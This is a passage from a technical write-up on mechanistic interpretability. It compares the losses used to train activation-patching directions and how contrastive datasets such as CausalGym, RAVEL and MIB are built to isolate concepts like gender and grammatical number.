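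The upper limit also makes the gradient small at the start of training. Suppose the source run gives "are" a probability of 0.99 and the patched run still gives it 0.001, with the rest on "is". The gradient of $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ with respect to the logit of "are" is −0.989, and that of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is −0.003, nearly 300 times smaller. Adam compensates when all gradients are small, but it doesn't rebalance the pairs within a batch, so pairs on which the patch has barely begun to work contribute less to the update than pairs on which it has about half its intended effect.

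### Cross-entropy on the source answer

DAS usually trains on a single answer. If $s$ is the correct token after the patch, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\ln q_s = -o_s + \ln\sum_v e^{o_v}$$

For a contrastive pair, $s$ is the source sentence's next word. Geiger and colleagues allow any differentiable loss in their definition of DAS and use cross-entropy in their experiments. They first map the network's output distribution to the possible outputs of the causal model, so that they compute the loss on answers rather than tokens.

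Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_s} = q_s - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_v} = q_v \quad (v \neq s)$$

The first derivative is negative for any $q_s$ below 1, so raising the source answer's logit always lowers the loss, even after the patched run has reached the source run's own output. In the invented example from the first section, $z$, the log odds of "are" over "is", is −2 on the base input and 3 on the source input. If "are" and "is" were the only two tokens, the loss would be $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$, which is 2.13 at $z = -2$ and 0.049 at $z = 3$. At $z = 6$, well beyond anything the source sentence produces, it is 0.0025. Cross-entropy is said to saturate because the loss is still falling at this point but has little further to fall.

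With a full vocabulary, the loss saturates much later. Suppose the source run gives "are" 0.60, "is" 0.03 and other words the remaining 0.37. The log odds are again 3, but the derivative with respect to the logit of "are" is −0.40, compared with −0.047 in the two-token case. Even if a patch exactly reproduced the source run, training would still push strongly to raise the probability of "are" above 0.60.

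*FlipGuard* (2024), a paper on training models from human preferences, states that the KL divergence from a fixed distribution equals the cross-entropy minus that distribution's entropy. The entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is, doesn't depend on the patch. Minimising $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is therefore the same as minimising cross-entropy with all of the source run's probabilities as labels. Cross-entropy on one token is the special case in which the target distribution gives that token a probability of 1. In the example, matching the source run means giving "are" a probability of 0.60, whereas cross-entropy on the label is lowest when that probability is 1.

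With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the base answer's logit $o_b$ is the base answer's probability $q_b$, so lowering the logit further barely reduces the loss if the base answer is already improbable. Suppose the source answer has a probability of 0.1 and the base answer 0.004. Raising the source answer's logit by 1 reduces the loss by 0.84, while lowering the base answer's logit by 1 reduces it by 0.0025. Both changes raise the log odds of the source answer over the base answer by 1, but the first reduces the loss more than 300 times as much.

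This happens in some of the tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied. In these tasks, the base sentence allows the word "ever" (as after "if the cousins are") and the source sentence does not. The models give "ever" a median probability of 0.003–0.006. Tanyel and Ayvaz first searched for the single direction with the largest effect on the log odds, and lowering the probability of "ever" made up 79–95% of that effect. In directions trained with cross-entropy, its share was 56–86 percentage points smaller. Nearly all the cases in which a direction could exceed the total effect $T$ but cross-entropy did not find one come from these tasks. Adding each pair again with base and source swapped should help, because "ever" is then the answer to be raised in half of the examples.

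### The logit difference

A simpler loss rewards the log odds directly:

$$L = -(o_s - o_b) = -z$$

The logit-difference loss is the base answer's logit minus the source answer's logit. Its derivatives are −1 for the source answer and +1 for the base answer at every value of $z$. The gradient on the base answer's logit is therefore the same however probable that answer is, and the loss never saturates. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Tigges and colleagues used this loss to train a sentiment direction in 2024.

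Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference as a measurement because it cancels out changes that affect both answers equally. In their example, a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". A part of the model that makes all names more likely raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, so it raises the probability of "Mary" without changing the difference.

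Probability also cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small contains two attention heads known to reduce the model's preference for the correct name in such sentences. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the average probability of that name was 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. Both heads stood out when the effect was measured by logit difference or KL divergence.

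These advantages don't carry over to training. The logit difference ignores every token except two, so an optimiser can increase it while making the rest of the prediction worse. Suppose that one patch gives "are" a probability of 0.60 and "is" 0.03, like the source run, and another gives "are" 0.01 and "is" 0.0001, with the remaining 99% on unrelated words. The second patch has ruined the prediction, yet it has the lower loss because its log odds are 4.6, compared with 3.0 for the first. Cross-entropy would favour the first patch, with a loss of 0.51 compared with 4.6 for the second.

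The effect can't grow without end because the patch can't move the state by more than the length of $\Delta$. Within that limit, the optimum is the direction with the largest average effect, whether or not the source input has an effect of that size.

### Squared error to a chosen effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz call losses that keep rewarding a larger effect effect-seeking, and those with a minimum at a particular effect target-aimed. The plainest target-aimed loss is a squared error. If $e_i$ is the change in $z$ that the patch produces on pair $i$, and $T_i$ is the total effect for that pair, the loss over $n$ pairs is

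$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (e_i - T_i)^2$$

With a target of $T_i = 5$, an effect of 3 and an effect of 7 both give a loss of 4. The gradient changes sign at the target, so gradient descent reduces effects above it. Calculating $T_i$ requires one run on each input and no labels beyond the two answers.

The choice of target matters most inside the network. A single position in a middle layer often passes on only part of the information, so training a direction there to reproduce all of $T$ forces it to have a larger effect than the site itself has. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also train with a second target, $G$, the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. This requires one more patched run per pair. The KL and Jensen-Shannon losses have the same problem as $T$, since their target is the complete source run wherever the patch is applied. A later section gives the measured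 effects for each loss.

A squared error can also miss the average effect, even when a direction with exactly the right average exists. Tanyel and Ayvaz construct an example with two pairs and three coordinates. For the first pair, only coordinate 1 affects the output, and the inputs differ by $\Delta_1 = (1, 3, 0)$. For the second, only coordinate 3 affects the output, and $\Delta_2 = (0, 0, 1)$. Both total effects are 1. The effects of a patch along $d = (d_1, d_2, d_3)$ are

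$$e_1 = d_1(d_1 + 3d_2), \qquad e_2 = d_3^2$$

The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ has effects of 2 and 0. Their average matches the target, but the loss is 1 because each pair is off by 1. The direction $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt2$ has an effect of 0.5 on both pairs, so its loss is only 0.25, although the average is half the target. The direction with the lowest loss has an average effect of about 0.71. Squaring the error of the average instead would give effects of 2 and 0 a loss of zero. When the output depends on the same direction for every pair, the pairs no longer conflict, and minimizing the squared error does give an effect of $T$, to a first approximation.

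Like the logit difference, a squared error on $z$ does not constrain any other tokens, so a patch could match the target exactly while making both answers improbable.

### Intermediate variables

Using the source run's output as the target makes sense for gender or number, but it fails for a variable that is an intermediate step in a longer calculation.

A model that adds three numbers might compute $(a + b) + c$, with the inner sum as an intermediate result. If the base input is (1, 2, 4) and the source input is (5, 3, 1), the inner sums are 3 and 8, and the answers are 7 and 9. If a direction carries only the inner sum, patching it replaces 3 with 8 but leaves $c = 4$ in place, so the model should answer 12, which is larger than the answer from either run.

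A loss that compares the patched output with the source run's distribution would have 9 as its target, so a direction that carries exactly the inner sum would have a high loss. To get 9, the patch must also copy $c$, or copy the final total at a layer where the model has already computed it. Training would therefore move the direction away from the inner sum, which is the variable the researcher is looking for.

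The earlier example of two equalities is a worse case. The base and source inputs both have the answer "false", but patching the left equality should produce "true". If the loss used the source run's output as the target, a patch that changed nothing would already score almost perfectly.

The correct target has to come from a causal model, which here has two equations, $S = a + b$ and output $= S + c$. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines an interchange intervention on such a model. We first run the causal model on the source input, which gives $S = 8$. We then run it on the base input with $S$ fixed at 8, which gives $8 + 4 = 12$. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls this result the counterfactual label.

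The two inputs need different values of $c$ for this to be informative. With (5, 3, 4) as the source, the expected answer is 12 and so is the source run's own answer, so matching the source run would work. But a direction that carried the final total would also give 12. With (5, 3, 1), each hypothesis leads to a different answer:

| What the patch copies | Answer |
|---|---|
| nothing | 7 |
| the inner sum | 12 |
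| only $c$ | 4 |
| the inner sum and $c$, or the total | 9 |

A program of this kind outputs one answer, not a distribution over the whole vocabulary, so DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which brings back the problem that only complete certainty minimises the loss. A possible remedy in this example is to run the language model on (5, 3, 4) and use its distribution as the target when patching from (5, 3, 1). That would give "12" a realistic probability while still distinguishing the inner sum from the total. It only works if we can write an input with the required combination of values and the model answers it correctly.

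A causal model can also supply a number as the target. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, *MIB* has a task that uses sentences like the one about John and Mary, and it scores this task by the squared distance between the network's logits and a causal model's logits.

### Terms that preserve other behaviour

None of these losses measures how the direction affects the model's output on text unrelated to the concept. An obvious remedy is to add a term that penalises changes to that output, but two attempts show that the terms are hard to balance.

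Roger tried one in order to get rid of contrastive pairs, which are hard to write for many concepts. The idea was to collect questions that a model can only answer by using the concept, and to find the direction whose removal damages the answers most while leaving other text alone. Removal here means ablation, which replaces the component along $d$ with a fixed typical value, so it needs no source run. As a test case, Roger used sentences such as "She forgot", after which GPT-2 XL gives "her" a much higher probability than "his". Removing gender should make the two about equally likely. The loss was

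$$L = \overline{\ln q_{\text{correct}}} - \overline{\ln q_{\text{incorrect}}} + \overline{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{sym}}}$$

where the bars are averages and the last term is the symmetrised KL divergence between the outputs with and without the ablation, on web text that Roger had filtered to leave out the concept.

Training with this loss didn't work. The learned direction never came close to the one CDE had found, and on new sentences, ablating the CDE direction always reduced the gap between "her" and "his" more than ablating the learned one. Roger suspects two causes. The loss carries little information because it uses only two words per sentence. It also encourages extreme results, in which some correct answers become very improbable and some incorrect ones very probable.

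The formula supports the second explanation. Its first two terms are an average log odds, which has no lower limit, whereas the goal was a gap of zero. Suppose that four sentences each have log odds of 3 for "her" over "his". An ablation that brings all four to 0 gives an average of 0, but so does one that leaves three at 3 and drives the fourth to −9. Pushing the fourth to −12 would lower the loss further. A squared gap would at least be smallest when the gap is zero. Roger moved on to CDE without settling which cause mattered more.

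Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, use a more careful combination of losses. Their intervention multiplies the vectors at many layers and positions by learned numbers, without copying anything from another run. A vector $h$ becomes $(1 + \beta\alpha)h$, where each location has its own $\alpha$. The model should favour the correct answer over a wrong one when $\beta = 1$ and do the opposite when $\beta = -1$. One of their prompts states that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital, with "Berlin" and "Paris" as the competing answers.

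Let $z_+$ and $z_-$ be the log odds of the correct answer over the wrong one under the two settings. Written as a loss, their objective is the average over prompts of

$$\max(0,\, m - z_+) + \max(0,\, m + z_-) + \lambda_F\left[D(Q_+\|P_0) + D(Q_-\|P_0)\right] + \lambda_M \sum|\alpha|$$

where $Q_+$ and $Q_-$ are the output distributions with the intervention and $P_0$ is the distribution without it. The first two terms reward the flip, but only until the log odds pass a margin $m$. They have the constant slope of a logit difference up to that point and are flat beyond it, so there is no reward for going further. The KL terms keep the output close to the original. The last term drives most of the $\alpha$ values towards zero, so that the intervention uses few locations.

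The KL terms also penalize the intended change, because they include the two answers along with all other tokens. If the original probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1 and the intervention swaps them without changing any other token's probability, the divergence is still 0.90. One could avoid this by leaving the answers out of the sum or by using unrelated text, as Roger did.

Stoehr and colleagues trained scaling interventions on GPT-2 small with many settings of $m$, $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_M$, and for comparison trained vectors that are added at the same locations. For each of two pairs of goals, they looked at the interventions that no other intervention beat on both goals. About half of these came from each method when the goals were flipping the answer and preserving the output, but about 85% came from scaling when the goals were flipping the answer and using few locations. No setting was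 best on every goal, and the interventions that flipped answers most reliably on the training prompts tended to disturb the output more on the test prompts.

The added vectors were generally more effective in training but lost much of their advantage on new prompts, a typical sign of overfitting. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, training one vector per layer and position means learning 1,459,200 numbers, compared with 912 for scaling. When Stoehr and colleagues repeated the training, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, although the locations where they changed the length of the state most were more consistent. A loss with several terms therefore doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A single shared direction has much less freedom than a vector at every location, but it is still worth repeating the training to see whether the direction changes.

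### Objectives with no target

Some methods have no target output at all. They look for vectors which, when added to the state at an early layer, change the state at a much later layer as much as possible. For a small vector $v$, the change at the later layer is approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the later state with respect to the earlier one. The objective is then

$$\max_{\|v\| = 1} \|Jv\|$$

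Its solution is the first right singular vector of $J$, which standard linear algebra can compute without a training loop. The next singular vectors, each perpendicular to those before it, have the next largest effects. More elaborate versions also use higher derivatives, because important directions in a language model need not be perpendicular.

A target-free search requires no pairs, labels or source runs, and it can find behaviours that nobody thought to test for. But its objective doesn't specify a concept, so someone has to add each vector to the model, read the output, and decide what the vector does. The search also doesn't use $\Delta$, which in patching ties the learned direction to a difference between real inputs, so it can return a direction along which ordinary inputs never vary. Such a direction may help show what a model could be made to do, but it gives no evidence about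 how the model represents gender.

The table compares the objectives. The preservation term is always an addition to one of the others.

| Objective | Target | Data needed | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrised KL divergence | the source run's distribution | contrastive pairs | copies any other difference between the inputs; wrong target for intermediate variables |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | the source run's distribution | contrastive pairs | same as above, with a weak gradient while the outputs barely overlap |
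| Cross-entropy | certainty of one answer | pairs and an answer, from the source sentence or a causal model | rewards effects beyond the source run's; barely lowers an improbable base answer |
| Logit difference | none, larger is always better | pairs and two answers | no stopping point; ignores all other tokens |
| Squared error | a chosen effect, such as $T$ or $G$ | pairs, two answers and extra runs to measure the target | can miss the average when pairs conflict; ignores all other tokens |
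| Preservation term | the model's output without the intervention | unrelated text or the same prompts | resists the intended change if it covers the answers |
| Largest downstream change | none | any prompts | finds influential directions with no link to a given concept |

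## Designing contrastive datasets

The losses that train a patch take their target from the source input or its label. In practice, the contrastive pairs therefore define the concept, whatever the researcher calls the learned direction.

### What a pair has to satisfy

Ideally, the two inputs in a pair differ only in the target concept. Suppose the first coordinate of a state encodes gender, the second encodes tense, and the log odds $z$ are their sum. If the source and base states differ by $\Delta = (2, 1)$ in every pair, the total effect $T$ is 3. A patch along the gender direction $(1, 0)$ has an effect of 2, or 67% of the total, although it copies gender perfectly. Fabien Roger therefore treats a direction's score on imperfect pairs as a lower bound on how good the direction is.

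The bound can fail when tense works against gender. With $\Delta = (2, -1)$, the total effect is 1, so the same patch scores 200%. Training on the original pairs also wouldn't return $(1, 0)$, because patching along the mixed direction $(0.89, 0.45)$ has the full effect of 3. A good direction may therefore score low on imperfect pairs, and training on such pairs may produce a high-scoring direction that mixes features. Extra differences that vary from pair to pair are less of a problem. One direction usually can't copy them all, so they mostly act as noise.

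A patch also needs matching positions in the two inputs. "Her" and "his" are one token each, so the sentences around them line up and CDE can patch every position. Sentences of different lengths need a matching rule, such as CausalGym's alignment by region.

Mistakes in this step are easy to miss. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released CausalGym code passes the base and source positions in swapped order. The swap is harmless when both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the end of the patched region, as they do in ten of the 29 tasks. In each of the other 19, the code reads a wrong token for 12–100% of the training pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the order and re-ran five small models. Patching along the difference between the two classes' average states, a direction that needs no training, had reached 58–78% of the score of whole-state patching. After the correction, it reached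 96–98%. Some positions may have to be left out. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* had to exclude verb positions in German and Dutch.

The concept must also have a clear effect on the next token, because the loss depends only on the output. If both inputs lead to nearly the same distribution, even a direction that does nothing has a low KL loss. The sentences in one CausalGym task start with "I know that" or "I know what" and then nest four clauses before the word that should depend on this choice. The task's total effect $T$ is 0.12 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and −0.10 in Pythia-160m. Tanyel and Ayvaz report effects as multiples of $T$, so they divide by these small numbers. One of their summary figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B is 0.40 with this task and 0.01 without it.

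Finally, the model should get both inputs right, or there may be no mechanism to find. In one task, Pythia-14m chooses correctly between "ever" and "never" in 38% of the sentences, which is worse than guessing. Whole-state patching moves the log odds by 0.10 on this task, but a trained direction moves them by 5.5.

Even a capable model can fail because of formatting. Without the special marker it needs at the start of the text, Gemma-2-9B names the wrong person in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured total effects of about −15 without the marker and between 10.7 and 12.9 with it.

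Some older patching studies added random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of using a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words of the same token length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise. In GPT-2 small, noise made an attention head that normally helps with the names task look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, and they recommend swapping in real words. Noise is also a problem for training a direction, because a noisy input has no answer of its own to use as a target.

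### Turning grammar tests into templates

CausalGym is based on SyntaxGym, a set of tests for whether language models follow English grammar. Each SyntaxGym item contains several versions of a sentence, some deliberately ungrammatical. One item has "The author near the senators is good" and the same sentence with "are", and the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "is". Each test suite has fewer than 50 items, too few to train a direction and test it on separate sentences.

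Arora and colleagues kept only the grammatical versions and turned each suite into a template. The regions of the sentence became slots, and the words found in a region across all items became the options for that slot. They removed by hand any option that led to doubtful grammar. Their program then draws a pair for subject-verb agreement in three steps:

1. Choose a different type for each sentence, singular for one and plural for the other.
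2. For each sentence, draw a subject and an expected next word of its type.
3. For every other slot, draw one option and use it in both sentences.

The last step removes a second difference in the original items. SyntaxGym always gives the distracting noun the opposite number from the subject, so the two grammatical versions are "The author near the senators is" and "The authors near the senator are". CausalGym uses the same distracting noun in both versions.

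SyntaxGym has 33 suites. Arora and colleagues dropped two about centre embedding because they couldn't form pairs of grammatical sentences from them, merged six about reflexive pronouns into three, and added a new task on gender, for a total of 29 tasks.

| Group | Tasks | Example, with the expected next words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | John/Jane walked because → he/she |
| Licensing (words that need a certain word earlier on) | 7 | No/The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown → any/some |
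| Garden path effects (misleading openings) | 6 | As the criminal slept/shot the woman → was/for |
| Gross syntactic state (whether another clause must follow) | 4 | While the/The lawyers lost the plans → they/full stop |
| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know that/what the uncle grabbed → him/full stop |

Every task has 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs, and both sets include each pair in both directions. If a test sentence already occurs in the training set, the program draws a new one.

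### Handwritten, edited and generated text

Roger wrote the gender data for CDE by hand, using 5 training patterns, each of which could be filled in many ways, and 11 test patterns of varying difficulty. The training sentences are simple, such as "She took" and "He took", which lead to "her" and "his". Writing the data by hand gives the most control, but the number of patterns limits the variety. The politics data uses pairs of prompts about the colour of a Republican or a Democratic state. It had only a third as many inputs, which Roger suspects was one reason for the poor results.

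Automatically editing natural text gives far more data. Roger later swapped the pronouns and names in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, but CDE worked much worse on these pairs. Roger doesn't identify a cause, but several are plausible. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a simple list of swaps makes mistakes. Words such as "mother" or "pregnant" can still indicate the original gender after the swap. The next word in a web page rarely depends much on gender, so most of the text provides little training signal.

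Natural text can also be used without editing. In one task, Tanyel and Ayvaz randomly pair positive and negative sentences from film reviews and follow each with "Overall the movie was just very", where the expected next word is "good" or "bad". The paired sentences differ in topic, length and vocabulary as well as in sentiment, so only the shared ending lines up. Patching a single word inside the review sentences would make little sense, but patching at the last position is still possible.

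A language model can also write the examples. For a concept related to truth, Roger had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, generate obvious facts with right and wrong answers, such as "The capital of France is" with "Paris" or "London". Each prompt lists five right or five wrong answers and then asks a sixth question, so the list determines whether the model should answer it correctly or incorrectly.

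Generating pairs saves effort but doesn't show what they have in common. Roger describes the resulting concept as something like "the prompt full of wrong facts", and notes that the direction might have captured only a pattern in the wrong answers' tokens.

### When the noun changes with its number

CausalGym samples the subjects of the two sentences in a pair independently, so one sentence can have "senators" and the other "minister". These subjects differ in meaning as well as number, and a direction trained on such pairs could in principle encode some of that difference in meaning.

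Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 2026 by making new pairs for the six tasks on number agreement. In each new pair, only the noun's number changes, as in "The senators that hurt the athletes" and "The senator that hurt the athletes". They also built a control set in which the noun changes but its number stays the same. In the control set, changing the noun moved the output by 0.00 $T$ on average.

The learned directions led to the same conclusion. With cross-entropy, their median effect ranged across models from 1.20 to 2.14 $T$ for the number-only pairs and from 1.17 to 2.09 $T$ for the original ones. (A later section explains why these effects are larger than $T$.) The change of noun therefore seems to be a harmless flaw in CausalGym, at least for effect size.

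Individual pairs can still have effects if the average effect is zero. If "senator" makes a plural verb slightly more likely than "minister" does, a pair that goes from "minister" to "senator" has a small effect, and a pair that goes the opposite way cancels it. These effects would add noise to training without favouring either answer.

The program also draws the expected next words separately, so they have a similar flaw. In one number-only pair, they are "have" and "was", which are different verbs. This mismatch does limited harm because the total effect is a change in the log odds of the same two words, so a general preference for "was" over "have" cancels.

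When pairs differ only in the subject's grammatical number, nearly every plural subject ends in "s", so a direction that represents that ending would pass the same tests as one that represents number. Including irregular plurals such as "children" would be one way to tell the two apart.

### Requiring other attributes to stay fixed

Even perfect minimal pairs can't show whether a direction also carries other information, because nothing else varies between the inputs. To test for this, the pairs must differ in several ways, and patching along the direction must copy only one of those differences.

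Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset of this kind from entities that each have several attributes. It includes 3,552 cities with their country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The other entity types are Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

Suppose that a researcher has a candidate direction or subspace for "continent". The source input is "Tokyo is a large city", and the base input is one of two questions about Paris:

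| Base input | Correct answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Asia |
| People in Paris speak | French |

The first answer should change to Tokyo's continent, and the second should not change to "Japanese". The benchmark scores the two requirements separately. For an attribute $A$, Cause is the share of questions about $A$ that the patched model answers with the source entity's value. Iso (for "isolate") is the share of questions about other attributes that it still answers with the base entity's value, averaged over those attributes. The final score is

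$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

A patch that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. Patching the whole state, which transfers everything about Tokyo, has a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0 if the two cities differ in every attribute. Both average 0.5, so only a score above 0.5 is evidence of separation.

A score below 1 can be due to the model as well as the method. For example, a city's country determines its continent. If a model derives the continent from the country, a patch that changes France to Japan should also change Europe to Asia. The benchmark would count this as a failure of the country direction, even though the direction carries exactly the right information. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may be inseparable in a given model, and treat evidence of this as a finding about how the model structures its knowledge.

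They usually evaluate only on questions that the model answers correctly, which satisfies the last condition above but makes the dataset depend on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz built simpler two-answer tasks from the same material, Gemma-2-9B had enough known entities for 23 tasks with its start marker but only 8 without it. This filtering also gives models of different sizes different questions, so a difference between their scores may partly reflect the data.

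### Several kinds of counterfactual for the same input

A base input can have many source inputs, and each shows something different. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore defines a set of source inputs for every task. For its multiple-choice questions, some sources change the letters or the order of the options, and others change the meaning of the question.

One of its prompts states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with the options A gray, B black, C white and D brown. The answer is D. Suppose that a direction is meant to carry the position of the right option in the list. A rival hypothesis is that it simply carries the answer letter. Working through some possible source prompts shows which of them can distinguish the two:

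| Change in the source prompt | Source answer | Result if the patch copies the position | Result if the patch copies the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown comes first | A | A | A |
| the letters are Q, R, S, T | T | D | T |
| both | Q | A | Q |
| the box is black | B | B | B |

Changing only the order or only the colour of the box can't separate the hypotheses. Changing only the letters can, but the position hypothesis then predicts the original answer, which is also the result of a patch that has no effect. Changing both the order and the letters is the most informative, because the hypotheses then predict answers that differ from each other and from the original.

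Sums with a carry work like the earlier example with an inner sum. If the base is 13 + 25 and the source is 17 + 25, copying the source's final result into the base gives 42, while copying only the carried 1 gives 48.

In the task about John and Mary, one source swaps the roles, so that Mary gives the apple and John receives it. A patch has to change which of the two names the model chooses. If the source instead replaces Mary with a random name, the model only has to prefer Mary to a name that isn't in the base sentence. *MIB* treats these as two different tasks, so it fixes the source inputs for every base input in advance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that built on the benchmark and kept these fixed pairings so that all methods faced the same comparisons.

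Which tasks are useful for a model also depends on how accurately it performs them. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the sentences about names right, but 6% of the multiple-choice questions. It gets none of the additions right, so there are no correct sums that a direction for the carried 1 could explain.

### Mirrored pairs

Arora and colleagues add every pair again with base and source swapped. They say this balances the labels perfectly and makes comparisons with probes fairer, because they fit a probe to the states of the base inputs and so need base inputs of both kinds.

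Mirroring also helps with the word "ever", where cross-entropy training did little to lower the probability of an already improbable base answer. "Ever" is the source answer in half of the mirrored pairs, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the problem almost disappeared with these pairs. Lowering the base answer's probability now made up 50–51% of the effect in 13 of the 14 models, for both the trained directions and the directions with the largest effect. In Gemma-2-9B, it made up 68% for the trained directions and 72% for the directions with the largest effect.

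A third benefit is mathematical. Let $v = (d^\top\Delta)\,d$ be the change that a patch makes to the state. Up to terms of third order, its effect on the log odds is

$$z(\text{patched}) - z(\text{base}) \approx w^\top v + \tfrac12\, v^\top H\,(v - \Delta)$$

where $w$ contains the first derivatives of $z$ and $H$ the second derivatives, both halfway between the base and source states. In the mirrored pair, $v$, $\Delta$, $w$ and $H$ all change sign. The first term stays the same, but the second changes sign, so it cancels in the average over the two pairs. This makes simple linear predictions of the average effect more accurate. The cancellation only works this neatly for the last state before the output. At earlier sites, the rest of the computation still depends on which sentence is the base.

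A pair and its mirror aren't independent, so 100 test pairs in CausalGym provide only 50 separate pieces of evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz keep each pair together with its mirror when they calculate confidence intervals.

### Held-out data and controls

A direction can overfit to the words in its training pairs, so researchers also test it on pairs with different words. Huang and colleagues test separately on new entities in the same question templates and on the same entities in new templates. *MIB*'s private test set for the task about John and Mary uses names and objects that appear in neither the training data nor the public test set.

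How much a held-out test can reveal depends on what is new. Let $e_i(d)$ be the effect of a direction on pairs about entity $i$, and split it into two parts:

$$e_i(d) = s(d) + r_i(d)$$

Here $s(d)$ is the average over all entities and $r_i(d)$ is specific to entity $i$. The $r_i(d)$ terms average to zero over new entities of the same kind, so the test removes any advantage from memorising the training entities. It can't remove anything that all the pairs share, so if gender always changes with tense, the held-out pairs have the same flaw.

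Learned directions tend to have weaker effects on templates they weren't trained on. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions on sentences about films, such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and tested them on other sentiment templates. The median effect was 0.83 $T$, compared with 3.35 $T$ for directions tested on the template they were trained on. For a set of grammatical constructions, the median effect fell from 1.61 $T$ to 0.45 $T$ when the test used new constructions. So much of what training finds can be specific to one type of sentence.

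Some of Roger's gender tests are even further from the training data. One uses the inputs "Arden loves to dance, but" and "Arden loves to fight, but", with "she" and "he" as the answers. Neither input contains a gendered word, so a direction can pass only if it encodes the gender the model infers from a stereotype. Other tests are in French. Roger also compares layers. If a patch for a complex concept works at the first or last layer, it is probably just swapping words, so success only in the middle layers is better evidence of an abstract concept.

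Held-out pairs test whether the direction has its intended effect on new examples, while control data test whether it also changes answers that should stay the same. For example, Roger patches the gender direction into pairs about politics and facts. This guards against directions that carry a lot of unrelated information, but it is a weaker test than RAVEL's, in which the other attributes belong to the same entity.

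A control task keeps the inputs and replaces the answers. For the gender task, Arora and colleagues replace "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give", then train again. A language model would not normally continue a sentence about John with "dog", so any success on the control task measures how well training can make the model produce arbitrary answers. They subtract this score from the score on the original task and call the difference selectivity.

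### How many pairs are enough

The four tasks in *MIB* range in size from 260 multiple-choice questions to about 75,000 sums. *CausalGym* shows that 200 pairs and their mirrors can be enough to train one direction, but a dataset can be less varied than its number of pairs suggests.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the test pairs of six sentiment templates combine only 10–21 different sentences, because each template has few single-token adjectives and verbs. Short word lists can also make the training and test sets overlap. In three of their grammatical tasks, 5–8 of the 50 test pairs also occur in the training data. They rebuilt the two tasks with the most overlap and reached the same conclusion for 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

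Small datasets also mean fewer training steps. The sentiment templates give a median of 25 updates in one pass through the data, compared with 100 for most other tasks. With a squared error aimed at $T$, the learned directions missed $T$ by a median of 8.4% on the sentiment templates and 3.0% over all tasks. Ten passes over the same sentences reduced the error on the sentiment templates to 4.4%, so repeating the data can make up for too few steps.

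### Clean pairs or varied text

A contrastive dataset can't have both the control of a template and the variety of real text. Templated pairs make a failure easier to interpret because the two sentences differ in only one way, such as "her" versus "his", so no other difference can explain it. But a direction that works on these pairs may work only for that sentence pattern. A direction that works on varied text probably generalizes, but a failure there may come from errors in the data.

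Training on templates and testing on varied text seems a reasonable compromise, and is close to what Roger did for gender. The training set can then be small enough to check by hand, and noise in the test set lowers the score without changing the learned direction.

The designer of a contrastive dataset must also choose how broadly it covers a concept such as gender. Pairs like "She took" and "He took" test whether the model matches one pronoun to another. Adding favourite colours brings in stereotypes, and adding names brings in what the model knows about those names. A language model may store these things together or separately. If it stores them separately, a direction learned from a broad dataset will be a compromise between them, while one learned from a narrow dataset should have a narrower name than "gender".

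A loss that uses full distributions saves the work of writing answers, but it needs cleaner pairs than one that uses labels. Labels allow messy pairs like those in RAVEL, though each answer should ideally be a single token in every model under study.

### Concepts that resist minimal pairs

Gender and number are convenient because English marks them with small words or endings that can change without altering the rest of the sentence. Many other concepts have no such marker. Centre-embedding is an example from within grammar, and Arora and colleagues had to drop the suites for it.

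Truth is harder to isolate. Changing "Paris" to "London" makes a statement about the capital of France false, but it also changes the city. Roger's lists of right and wrong answers keep the final question the same, but five answers earlier in the prompt differ. Political orientation is similarly hard to isolate because "Republican" and "Democrat" are associated with different people, places and colours as well as different views.

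Some concepts are logically linked, so they can't vary independently. Replacing Paris with Berlin changes the country but not the continent, while changing the continent also changes the country, except within countries that span two continents. A dataset can therefore include many pairs in which only the country changes, to show that a continent direction doesn't carry the country. It can include far fewer pairs to show that a country direction doesn't carry the continent.

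For such concepts, researchers can accept pairs with several differences and add labels that identify the relevant one. Alternatively, they can use a method that doesn't need pairs, but Roger's attempt at one, which used ablation and a preservation term, failed even for gender.

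## Causal Direction Extraction tested on gender, politics and false facts

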